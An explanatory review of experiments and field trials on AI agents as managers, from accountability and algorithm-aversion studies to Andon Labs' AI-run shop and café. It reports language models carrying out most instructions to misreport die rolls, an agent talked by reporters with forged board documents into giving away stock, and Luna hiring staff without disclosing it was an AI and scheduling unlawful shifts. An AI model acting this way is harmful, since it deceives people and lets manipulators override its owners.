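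Managers in these firms gave even an unnamed AI tool 19 points, so the job title widened a gap that already existed. The researchers recommend giving every agent a human owner who is accountable for its work, and setting minimum standards for review. This is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't test it. Another group, in which each manager knew beforehand that she alone would be accountable for ALEX-3's errors, could have shown whether it helps.

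### How far to trust the subgroup

The researchers assigned the supposed authors at random, so a difference between the ALEX-3 and tool groups in the same kind of firm is good evidence that the description caused it, unless the difference arose by chance. But they didn't assign which firms had agents on their organisation charts, and those firms were larger and their managers more junior. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an agent to a firm's chart would make its managers less careful.

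Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where people find it credible, and that managers at a firm with no AI employees see ALEX-3 as just a story in an experiment. They checked whether managers' daily use of AI, work in the technology industry or firm size produced the same pattern, and none did. This makes their explanation more plausible, but firms with agents on their organisation charts could differ in other ways that nobody measured.

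The subgroup is also small, with about 190 members, or some 60 for each supposed author, if they returned at the same rate as everyone else. The paper compares the two kinds of firm on about two dozen outcomes, so one or two would probably differ significantly by chance. Four did, but these are two findings, lower accuracy and more requests for review, each measured in two ways. The evidence on requests for review is stronger. The shift in accountability is not significant by the usual standard, because a difference that large would occur by chance roughly 6 to 8 times in 100.

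Such results are more convincing if the researchers planned the comparison before seeing the data. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but doesn't mention accountability. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers chose the subgroup in advance.

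The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had only just started using the tool, whereas the others read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months. That can't be the whole explanation, because managers in other firms read the same descriptions and checked both equally well. About a quarter of the tool group couldn't correctly say afterwards who had written the drafts, which may have hidden a real effect in the full sample.

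The result justifies repeating the experiment with many more managers from firms that have AI agents on their organisation charts. Until someone does, it is weak evidence that AI job titles make managers careless, and no evidence that they do so in firms where such titles are new.

### People who take more of the blame

In four experiments with about 1,800 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people who work with an AI colleague hold themselves more responsible when something goes wrong. We would expect them to hold themselves less responsible if an AI colleague made it easier to pass on blame.

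Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with a partner, either an AI system or a human colleague. In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined being that employee. In the story, an internal audit found the pair responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which partner caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was entirely responsible.

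| Experiment | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, participant as employee | 48 | 41 |
| Loans too large to repay, participant as employee | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination, participant as employee (repeat) | 56 | 45 |
| Discrimination, judging an employee called Jo | 64 | 55 |

In the remaining experiment, participants judged another employee. That employee's share was 11 points higher with an AI partner, even when the error was only a wrong file number. The researchers didn't register their plans in advance, but the same effect appeared in four separate samples, so a fluke is unlikely. Jo's nine extra points look like the beginnings of a moral crumple zone, since nothing in the story suggested Jo had done anything wrong.

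The researchers think people assign responsibility to whoever seems freer to choose. In one experiment, participants rated the employee as having more autonomy than an AI partner, and these ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had didn't explain the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so the evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

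The loan experiments conflict less with the findings of Wiles and colleagues when the comparisons match. They compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues' main result comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues also found that, in firms without agents on their charts, managers accepted about 4 points more accountability when the author was ALEX-3 than when it was the human Alex. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the loan experiments. Managers accepted less accountability for ALEX-3's work, by about 6 points, only in firms with agents on their charts.

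The tasks also differed. The managers had just spent 20 minutes working on actual documents, whereas participants in the loan experiments read about a mistake that never happened, and people may be more generous about blame when it is imaginary. The bank's AI was a partner, while ALEX-3 was a subordinate with its own work, and a manager may feel that a subordinate's mistakes belong to the subordinate. Participants in the loan experiments could also blame only two parties, so anyone who thought it silly to hold software responsible had to assign the points to the human, although the bank's leaders might have deserved them.

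Perceived autonomy could explain both sets of results. An AI system that helps with loan forms seems to have little choice about what it does, so people blame the human working with it. An agent with a job title and a place on the organisation chart may seem to have more choice. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when the AI has broad delegated authority. That test would be much closer to the situation of a senior AI agent, whose supervisors might blame it more readily than the bank employees blamed theirs.

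### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

Supervisors also decide what to ask the AI to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether delegating to a machine makes people ask for things they wouldn't do themselves. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

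Some of the 597 people in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The rest instructed a simple computer program to report for them, in one of three ways. The share who were fully honest depended heavily on the method:

- About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2".
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program.
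- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The researchers' explanation is that people want to profit without seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15% figure needs some caution, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would usually have counted as a cheat. However, the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

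This matters for senior roles because more senior agents are more likely to be given goals as instructions. A regional director who would never alter a timesheet might tell the garden centres' agent to cut wage costs by 5% and not ask how. The agent could then do it by rounding every late finish down to the nearest quarter of an hour, even though she never asked it to alter timesheets.

People can also instruct an AI in ordinary language, so the researchers had 390 participants write instructions telling both a human and an AI model how to report die rolls. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask the AI to cheat significantly more than the human. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from the AI. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income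 and the human to declare 85%.

The bigger difference was in how often people and AI models obeyed. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the die task, both nearly always followed honest instructions, so the dishonesty started with the person giving the orders. An employee who refuses a dishonest order is a check on the boss, and a firm loses that check if it replaces her with an obedient AI agent.

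Warning the AI reduced cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of the participant's instruction. With a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die task. This is a problem for firms, which can't write a specific ban for every dishonest thing an agent might do to meet a sales target. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may refuse more often. The results for rules, examples and the dial don't depend on those models, because the researchers wrote simple programs for those tests.

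In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Firms that choose an AI manager by its results could also pick a dishonest one unintentionally if nobody checks how it got those results.

### Small stakes and short sessions

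Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The bank's audit was fictional, the die rolls were worth at most 60 cents, and managers who missed an error in ALEX-3's budget did not lose their jobs. Managers facing real sanctions might check more carefully, and they might also put more effort into showing that the error was ALEX-3's.

Twenty minutes is also too short for a manager to get to know an agent. A director who reads the same agent's memos every week can learn that it is reliable on delivery dates but not on discounts, and check the discounts. She can also get used to finding nothing wrong and stop reading, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. An experiment with planted errors can't show which of these would happen, because she would see all the errors in one sitting, whereas in an office there might be one serious mistake in three months of good memos.

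A longer trial has begun at a large consulting firm, but it addresses a different question. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes plans to invite about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Half would receive credit for doing so, through recognition and better chances of promotion. The main outcome is whether employees sign up. The researchers will also ask what oversight people want over their AI coworkers, but the stated outcomes don't include how well anyone checks the agents' work. To find out whether a place on the organisation chart makes managers careless, a firm would have to add its agents to the chart in some randomly chosen teams and count the errors managers missed over the next six months.

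## Experiments on people who work under an AI manager

The regional director can reject the AI agent's memos, but a cashier has to work the shifts the agent assigns. If the agent also rated the cashiers' work and set their bonuses, a cashier with a bad rating could complain, work less hard or leave. A firm would want to know whether workers react this way more often to an AI manager than to a human who makes the same decisions.

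Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests that people tend to reject advice or decisions from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. They also tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, and to object more to algorithms that decide alone than to ones that only advise. But some studies find that people prefer the algorithm. An employee can't ignore her manager the way she could ignore advice she distrusts, so any aversion to an AI manager has to appear in other ways, such as lower trust or less effort.

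*AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes studies in which participants imagined working in a job. Pay and monitoring were the same for everyone, but half had an AI boss and half had a human regional manager. Participants trusted the AI boss much less than the human one, even when both made the same decisions.

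People who have worked under an AI manager seem to mind it less than people who are only asked about the idea. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 experiment on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers under AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. But when the same researchers surveyed people about replacing human managers with AI, most respondents strongly disapproved.

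### Three rounds at the Iron Pickaxe Factory

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a workplace built inside Minecraft, a video game where players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The 382 workers first rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. In each of three rounds, each worker then had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe while a manager watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker on the same scale, and the rating determined a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

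The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of four kinds of manager:

- *Human:* another player, who had been among the first to pass the training session.
- *Human with AI advice:* a similar player, who saw a recommendation from the rule-based AI before giving each rating.
- *Rule-based AI:* a program that rated workers by how quickly they got through the steps towards an iron pickaxe, following principles that people had set.
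- *Decision-tree AI:* a program that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The researchers trained it on ratings that online workers had given to videos of people playing.

| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents | No detectable difference |
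| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents | No detectable difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than human managers did, but the workers' reported motivation and sense of fair treatment were not detectably lower. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less, and its workers felt less motivated and less fairly treated.

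Random assignment should have made the four groups about equally skilled, so the AI managers were probably paying less for similar work. The human ratings weren't necessarily correct, because human managers received 50 cents a round whatever ratings they gave and so lost no money by being generous. But their ratings were close to the workers' ratings of themselves, which would have earned the workers an average of about 28 cents a round.

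The rule-based AI rated workers as beginners only half as often as human managers did, so fewer workers got nothing. Nearly all its savings on pay came from hardly ever rating anyone as advanced. A firm that did this might lose its best staff, but players in the experiment had no other employer to go to.

Human managers who received the AI's advice gave fewer top ratings than those who didn't, but still far more than the AI would have given, so they were not simply accepting its recommendations.

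### Why lower pay didn't seem less fair

Workers' sense of fairness depended strongly on how a human manager's rating compared with their own. This link was only about half as strong under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people see a machine as impartial and without intentions, so a low rating from one feels less like an insult. Workers who thought a rating was fair tended to be more motivated in the next round, which could explain why those under the rule-based AI didn't lose motivation.

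The group whose human managers had AI advice provides some support for this explanation. These workers knew only that their manager was human, and their sense of fairness again depended on whether they got the rating they expected.

However, Dong and colleagues inferred the muted emotional reaction without measuring it. They asked workers about fairness, enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice, but not whether a rating made them angry or hurt. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the results under the decision-tree AI. Its workers saw the same robot figure and the same label saying that their manager was an AI program, yet the link between ratings and perceived fairness was not detectably weaker than under a human manager. Knowing that the manager is a machine therefore can't be enough to mute the reaction.

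Disappointing ratings may also have cost workers less under the rule-based AI. Most workers whom it rated below their own estimate had called themselves advanced and got an intermediate rating, which still paid 20 cents. Human managers gave twice as many beginner ratings, so their disappointing ratings may have been more likely to cost a worker the whole bonus. Comparing only workers who lost the same amount would help to separate the two explanations.

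The experiment also can't rule out some loss of motivation under the rule-based AI. The estimated change was −0.07, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.05. The estimate for the decision-tree AI, −0.14, falls inside that range. A detectable drop under only the decision-tree AI therefore isn't good evidence that the two systems affected motivation differently, and "without demotivation" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

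The sums were also small. Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 33 cents less over three rounds than those under human managers, but everyone also received $7.80 for taking part, so their total pay was only about 4% lower. They couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't find out that other workers were earning more. A cashier who lost 40% of her wages might be unable to pay her rent, and she would soon hear what cashiers in other shops were earning. About 70% of the workers in the experiment were male, their average age was 26, and the session lasted about 40 minutes.

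### What happens when people can object

A study by Jason Thatcher and four co-authors, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, looked at volunteer Wikipedia editors, who could talk to each other and complain. It is a case study, not an experiment. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* describes the study.

In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removed spam, profanity and deliberately false information. It caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also undo honest contributors' edits. Thatcher and his colleagues analysed weeks of public debate from when Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot. Contributors couldn't change the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, which took their complaints to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited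 its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate later fell.

Thatcher says the study shows that people push back when a bot has authority over them. But these were unpaid volunteers taking part in an approval process that invited objections, so they risked little by complaining. An employee might worry about losing her job. The study also didn't compare ClueBot with a human moderator who made the same mistakes, so it can't show that people resisted ClueBot because it was a bot.

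Still, the case is a reason not to read too much into how calmly the Minecraft workers took their lower pay, since they had nobody to complain to and no colleagues to compare experiences with. The case also suggests that objections can improve an automated manager. The garden centres could set up a staff committee with the power to order changes to the agent's rota rules, and would probably learn about mistakes that head office had missed.

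### An AI that interviews job applicants

The strongest evidence for giving an AI part of a manager's work comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Over three months in 2025, the experiment randomly allocated 67,056 eligible applications. About 40,100 went to an AI voice agent for interview, about 13,600 went to a human recruiter, and the remaining applicants could choose either.

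The voice agent, Anna AI, told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. A recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's results in a standard test of language and analytical skills, and decided whether to offer a job. Anna therefore did a task that managers often do, but had no authority to hire.

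| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 | 12% |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 46 | 54 | 17% |

The sample was large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain any of these gains. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters for predictions, 48% thought retention would be worse with AI interviews and only 13% thought it would be better.

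The AI interviews led to more people starting work than the human interviews did, but in both groups 82% of those who started were still there after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that candidates who accepted an offer and started the job were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them. In Jabarian and Henkel's paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. In their 2026 revision, they also report that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

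#### Where the gain came from

The researchers think the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least nine of the 14 possible topics, while the median for human recruiters was five. The 2026 version adds that the AI's interviews were more consistent while still adapting to each applicant. When recruiters ask different questions, some of the apparent differences between applicants come from the interviewers.

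In the human group, recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas in the AI group they judged recordings and transcripts of interviews they hadn't conducted. Some of the gain might also come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI. An extra group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided would have tested this.

When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, perhaps because they could have the interview immediately. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human. Applicants found AI interviews less natural but were about as likely to recommend the firm afterwards. In a survey with a 14% response rate, about 3% of people interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a human.

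The AI interviews also had drawbacks. In the transcripts, 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and the system failed in 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a human, so the AI made their time scarcer, as in the queueing model.

The comparison was fair because it counted everyone assigned to each interviewer, including those who refused or hung up. *Better Together* (2025), which reports other field experiments on AI interviews, shows why this matters. In one experiment, the researchers invited 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did may have wanted the job more than the others. A firm that looked only at them could credit the AI with finding keen applicants, when the length of the interview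 had put the others off.

It isn't clear how far Jabarian and Henkel's results apply elsewhere. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. He accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended. The researchers had registered the experiment publicly, and they say that PSG had no part in the analysis.

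### Why the results conflict

Dong and colleagues review earlier experiments, some of which found that AI management reduced motivation and others that it raised productivity. The results differ partly because the experiments used different methods.

Some experiments, such as the HKUST studies, only ask people to imagine an AI boss. People then react to their idea of AI, which may be worse than the experience of working under it. In the MTurk experiment, people's behaviour contrasted with their opinions, which fits this explanation.

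In other experiments, people do a real task but are falsely told that an AI is in charge. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes one in which participants believed that an AI manager was choosing the best player for a bonus, when the choice was random. Such experiments can isolate the effect of the label, but they can't show how an AI would treat its staff, because no AI makes the decisions. The two AI managers in Minecraft did rate people's work, and people reacted differently to them even though both had the same label.

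People can also react differently to a single decision than to a series of them. A worker may shrug off one disappointing bonus but stop trying after six months of low ratings. Or she might get used to an AI manager that seemed strange on the first day. The Minecraft workers had three rounds, which is better than one but covers much less time than a job does.

Reactions also depend on what workers expect from a human manager. Those who expect a human boss to be biased against them have good reason to prefer a machine, and several studies cited by Dong and colleagues found more favourable reactions to AI among such people. But people can also be prejudiced against an AI manager. In a 2026 experiment by Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri, summarised by Trinity College Dublin, teams of three solved a puzzle and a manager awarded one player a small bonus. Players who missed out reacted more negatively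 when the AI manager was presented as female, although the decision was the same.

Jobs also provide more than pay. *AI and jobs* cites research in which people thought that having an algorithm for a boss signalled lower status, because it suggested the work was simple. In other research, people found a supportive message less empathetic if they thought an AI had written it. Both problems could matter to a shop manager who has worked for the chain for ten years and now reports to software, though neither is likely to matter much to someone making pickaxes for 40 minutes.

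### Accepted decisions and fair ones

A firm that surveys workers about their manager can learn how they feel, but not whether the manager treats them properly. Participants in the HKUST studies trusted an AI boss less than a human who made identical decisions. In the Minecraft experiment, workers under the rule-based AI earned much less than those under human managers for similar work, but the two groups thought their ratings were about equally fair.

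Fewer applicants reported gender discrimination after being interviewed by the AI. This is a benefit in itself if they found the interview less unpleasant, but it doesn't show whether discrimination in hiring fell. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the offers that equally qualified men and women received after each kind of interview.

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", in which an AI manager cuts pay without causing the complaints that would normally restrain a human manager. "Exploitation" may be too strong a word for this experiment, because nobody established what the pickaxes were worth or which managers rated the work correctly. But the warning is reasonable. If workers complain less about low ratings from an AI, a firm can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the ratings are right.

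Researchers can examine an AI manager's decisions directly. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people and 21 language models play a manager assigning a task to either a human or an AI worker. In some cases, the AI worker would do the task better but the human would enjoy it. Comparing the choices shows how much weight each manager gives to the human's enjoyment, even if the human would not have complained.

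A firm could do something similar before letting an AI agent set bonuses. At the garden centres, two experienced shop managers could rate a sample of cashiers' work without seeing the agent's ratings. If the agent consistently rated the work lower than the managers did, the chain would have to find out why before it paid anyone less.

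## Trials in which an AI ran a business

The AI managers in the Minecraft experiment only rated people's work, and they were stingier than human managers. In a few live trials, AI agents have run a whole small business. Luna, the best-documented AI boss, was too lenient. It runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real work, owns the shop. By May the company also had a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona.

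### The vending machine and its chief executive

Both trials grew out of Project Vend, which began in 2025. Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could get the same drink free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one of them asked why it gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point but was offering discounts again within days.

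For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model, a customer database, and better tools for tracking stock and taking payment. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which as chief executive set sales targets and ruled on requests for leniency towards customers. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half during this phase. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it, as discounts do. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive had been little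 help, and attributed more of the improvement to procedures such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Cash, the supervisor, and Claudius, its subordinate, both ran on Claude, so they probably had the same weaknesses. Both favoured a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them that the United States had banned onion futures in 1958. A firm that wants one AI agent to supervise another would do better to run the supervisor on a different model, or to give the job to a person.

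The Wall Street Journal tried a similar vending machine in its newsroom. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, stopped them only briefly. The reporters forged documents from the company's board, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

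### What Luna could decide

According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), an AI called Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the shop's stock, prices, opening hours and look, and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line and the security cameras.

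According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, Luna mostly makes decisions without human input, including those on ordering, pricing, staff schedules and supplier negotiations. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board", which seems to mean people at Andon Labs. Andon Labs also helps with permits.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Its launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), said "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then added "For now." A monitoring system alerts the company if Luna breaks its instructions, and staff can then step in through the messaging app Slack.

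Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that staff could look at almost every customer conversation at its vending machines, but could not review all the reasoning and tool use behind them. Other AI agents therefore watched for problems such as scams and inappropriate emails. This is an early case of the shortage of reviewing time in the queueing model, and it occurred at a company whose main business is watching agents.

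Luna hired quickly. It held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off, and offered some applicants a job after one call. It sensibly turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. But it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Its stated reason was that saying so in the advertisement would deter good applicants. The voice agent in the Philippine hiring experiment told every applicant at the start of the call that it was an AI, and few refused to talk to it.

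### Eggs, mugs and missing shifts

On the day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on the review site Yelp. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why a certain brand of tea suited the shop. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed within minutes to admit that Andon Market doesn't sell tea.

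Luna's decision rights also left the human staff unable to help customers when it was offline. Two members of a digital psychiatry team, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited in June to buy two mugs. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but nobody answered. The employee in the shop could have completed the sale without Luna, but no one had authorised them to take cash or a card. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

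When Andon Labs' agents managed people, they approved every request for time off and gave no formal warning for 27 late arrivals. They also posted a salary publicly and scheduled an unlawful run of shifts that the researchers had to stop. A lenient manager can still wrong its staff, and approving every request for time off leaves other people to cover the shifts.

After Luna saw an employee on camera using a phone during a quiet spell, it tightened the phone rule in the staff handbook.

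At Andon Café, Mona handles purchasing, administration and staff matters, according to *Kom för sent till jobbet*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. Fortune reports that the café passed a labour inspection. This counts in the trial's favour, although people at Andon Labs had also been looking after the working conditions.

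Mona was worse at ordering food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, gives examples from Andon Labs' account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The baristas knew more about the kitchen than Mona did, but found out about the orders only when they were delivered.

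#### How much money the shop lost

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which summarises a TIME magazine investigation. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told TIME that Luna's management style and business decisions had contributed to the losses.

The fall in the account balance is weaker evidence against Luna than it looks. Some of the money went on fitting out the shop and buying stock, which any new shop has to do before it sells anything. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would explain nearly all of the fall if it came out of the same account. The founders never expected the shop to make much money, as SFist (2026) reported soon after it opened, but Luna forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.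 That forecast was wrong, but many people who open gift shops make the same mistake.

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes the dismissal in the rest of its title as "Leading to Financial Losses". However, the losses cover five months, most of which had passed before anyone lost a job.

### How an employee came to lose a job

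On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The events recorded in the conversation logs were less dramatic than that claim suggests.

Andon Labs had asked Luna whether the shop had any basic rules for staff. It had none, so Luna wrote a handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, dates this to six days before Luna hired the worker. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reports that under the attendance rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

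Luna then stopped using the handbook. A language model can use only the text in its current input, and an agent that runs for months produces far more text than will fit, so it has to store older material and search for it when it's relevant. The handbook was still in storage, but Luna didn't search for it.

The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna recorded only six of these late arrivals. One day the worker promised to arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet. The worker clocked in at 11:08. Other complaints included snacks bought on the company card. When the worker left the shop empty during a shift, Luna ordered the worker to come straight back, checked the door camera and reported the incident to the Board.

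Eventually an Andon Labs employee told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It argued that dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file".

The Andon Labs employee replied that several conversations about lateness had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended parting ways. Petersson admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

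People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, agreed with it and carried it out, apparently in July. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna had advised doing this through a conversation, so a human had to do it.

#### Who decided

A person raised the problem, supplied the evidence that turned a warning into a dismissal, hinted at the answer, approved it and broke the news, so "AI boss fires human" describes the case poorly. The case is closer to the reverse of Aghion and Tirole's rubber stamp, because Luna was nominally the manager but came to agree with what somebody else already wanted.

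Luna also accepted the claim about earlier conversations without asking when they happened or what the worker was told. The claim may well have been true, but a careful manager would want a note of those conversations before relying on them to dismiss someone. A human reviewer would want the same once California's new law takes effect.

Petersson's defence is that a human manager would have acted much sooner, so Luna was no harsher than a person. Felix Carson, who also works in the shop, agreed about the timing. They are probably right, since few shops would put up with 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts. But delay isn't always kinder, because an early warning might have saved the worker's job. The handbook's penalties are for *unexcused* lateness, and Luna had excused it repeatedly. A worker whose boss keeps replying "no problem" has some reason to think the lateness is acceptable.

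The worker's account is missing. TIME asked the worker for comment and got no reply, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian summary, and TIME agreed with Andon Labs not to publish the worker's name. A satirical version of the story with invented names is also circulating, so any account that names the worker is suspect.

#### Where the press accounts disagree

The model behind Luna is Claude Opus 4.8, according to Mint and Andon Labs' own announcement. The Next Web names it as Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably because that was the model when the shop opened.

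A more important disagreement is about earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) also mentions repeated warnings. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Luna's message that there was no formal step on file, or with its habit of telling the worker not to worry. Reporters may have credited Luna with conversations that people at Andon Labs held offline. Luna's message is better evidence than a later summary because it was written at the time of the events.

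#### Would another model have done the same?

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven leading AI models and announced that most would have made the same decision. This makes it less likely that the recommendation was peculiar to Opus 4.8. But if the replay included the leading question, it tested whether the models would agree with a strong hint from their owner. It would be harder for a model to notice the lateness unprompted in the third week, while also arranging a delivery and handling a customer's call.

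An incident after the dismissal suggests that a newer model might not. By then, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee said they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the lateness as no issue.

### A start-up staffed by agents

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI for his podcast *Shell Game*, without the backing of a company like Andon Labs. His co-founders and staff were AI agents, including Kyle Law, the chief executive, and Ash Roy, the head of technology. Over a few months, with a lot of human help, they produced a working prototype called Sloth Surf, which wastes time on the internet on behalf of its users.

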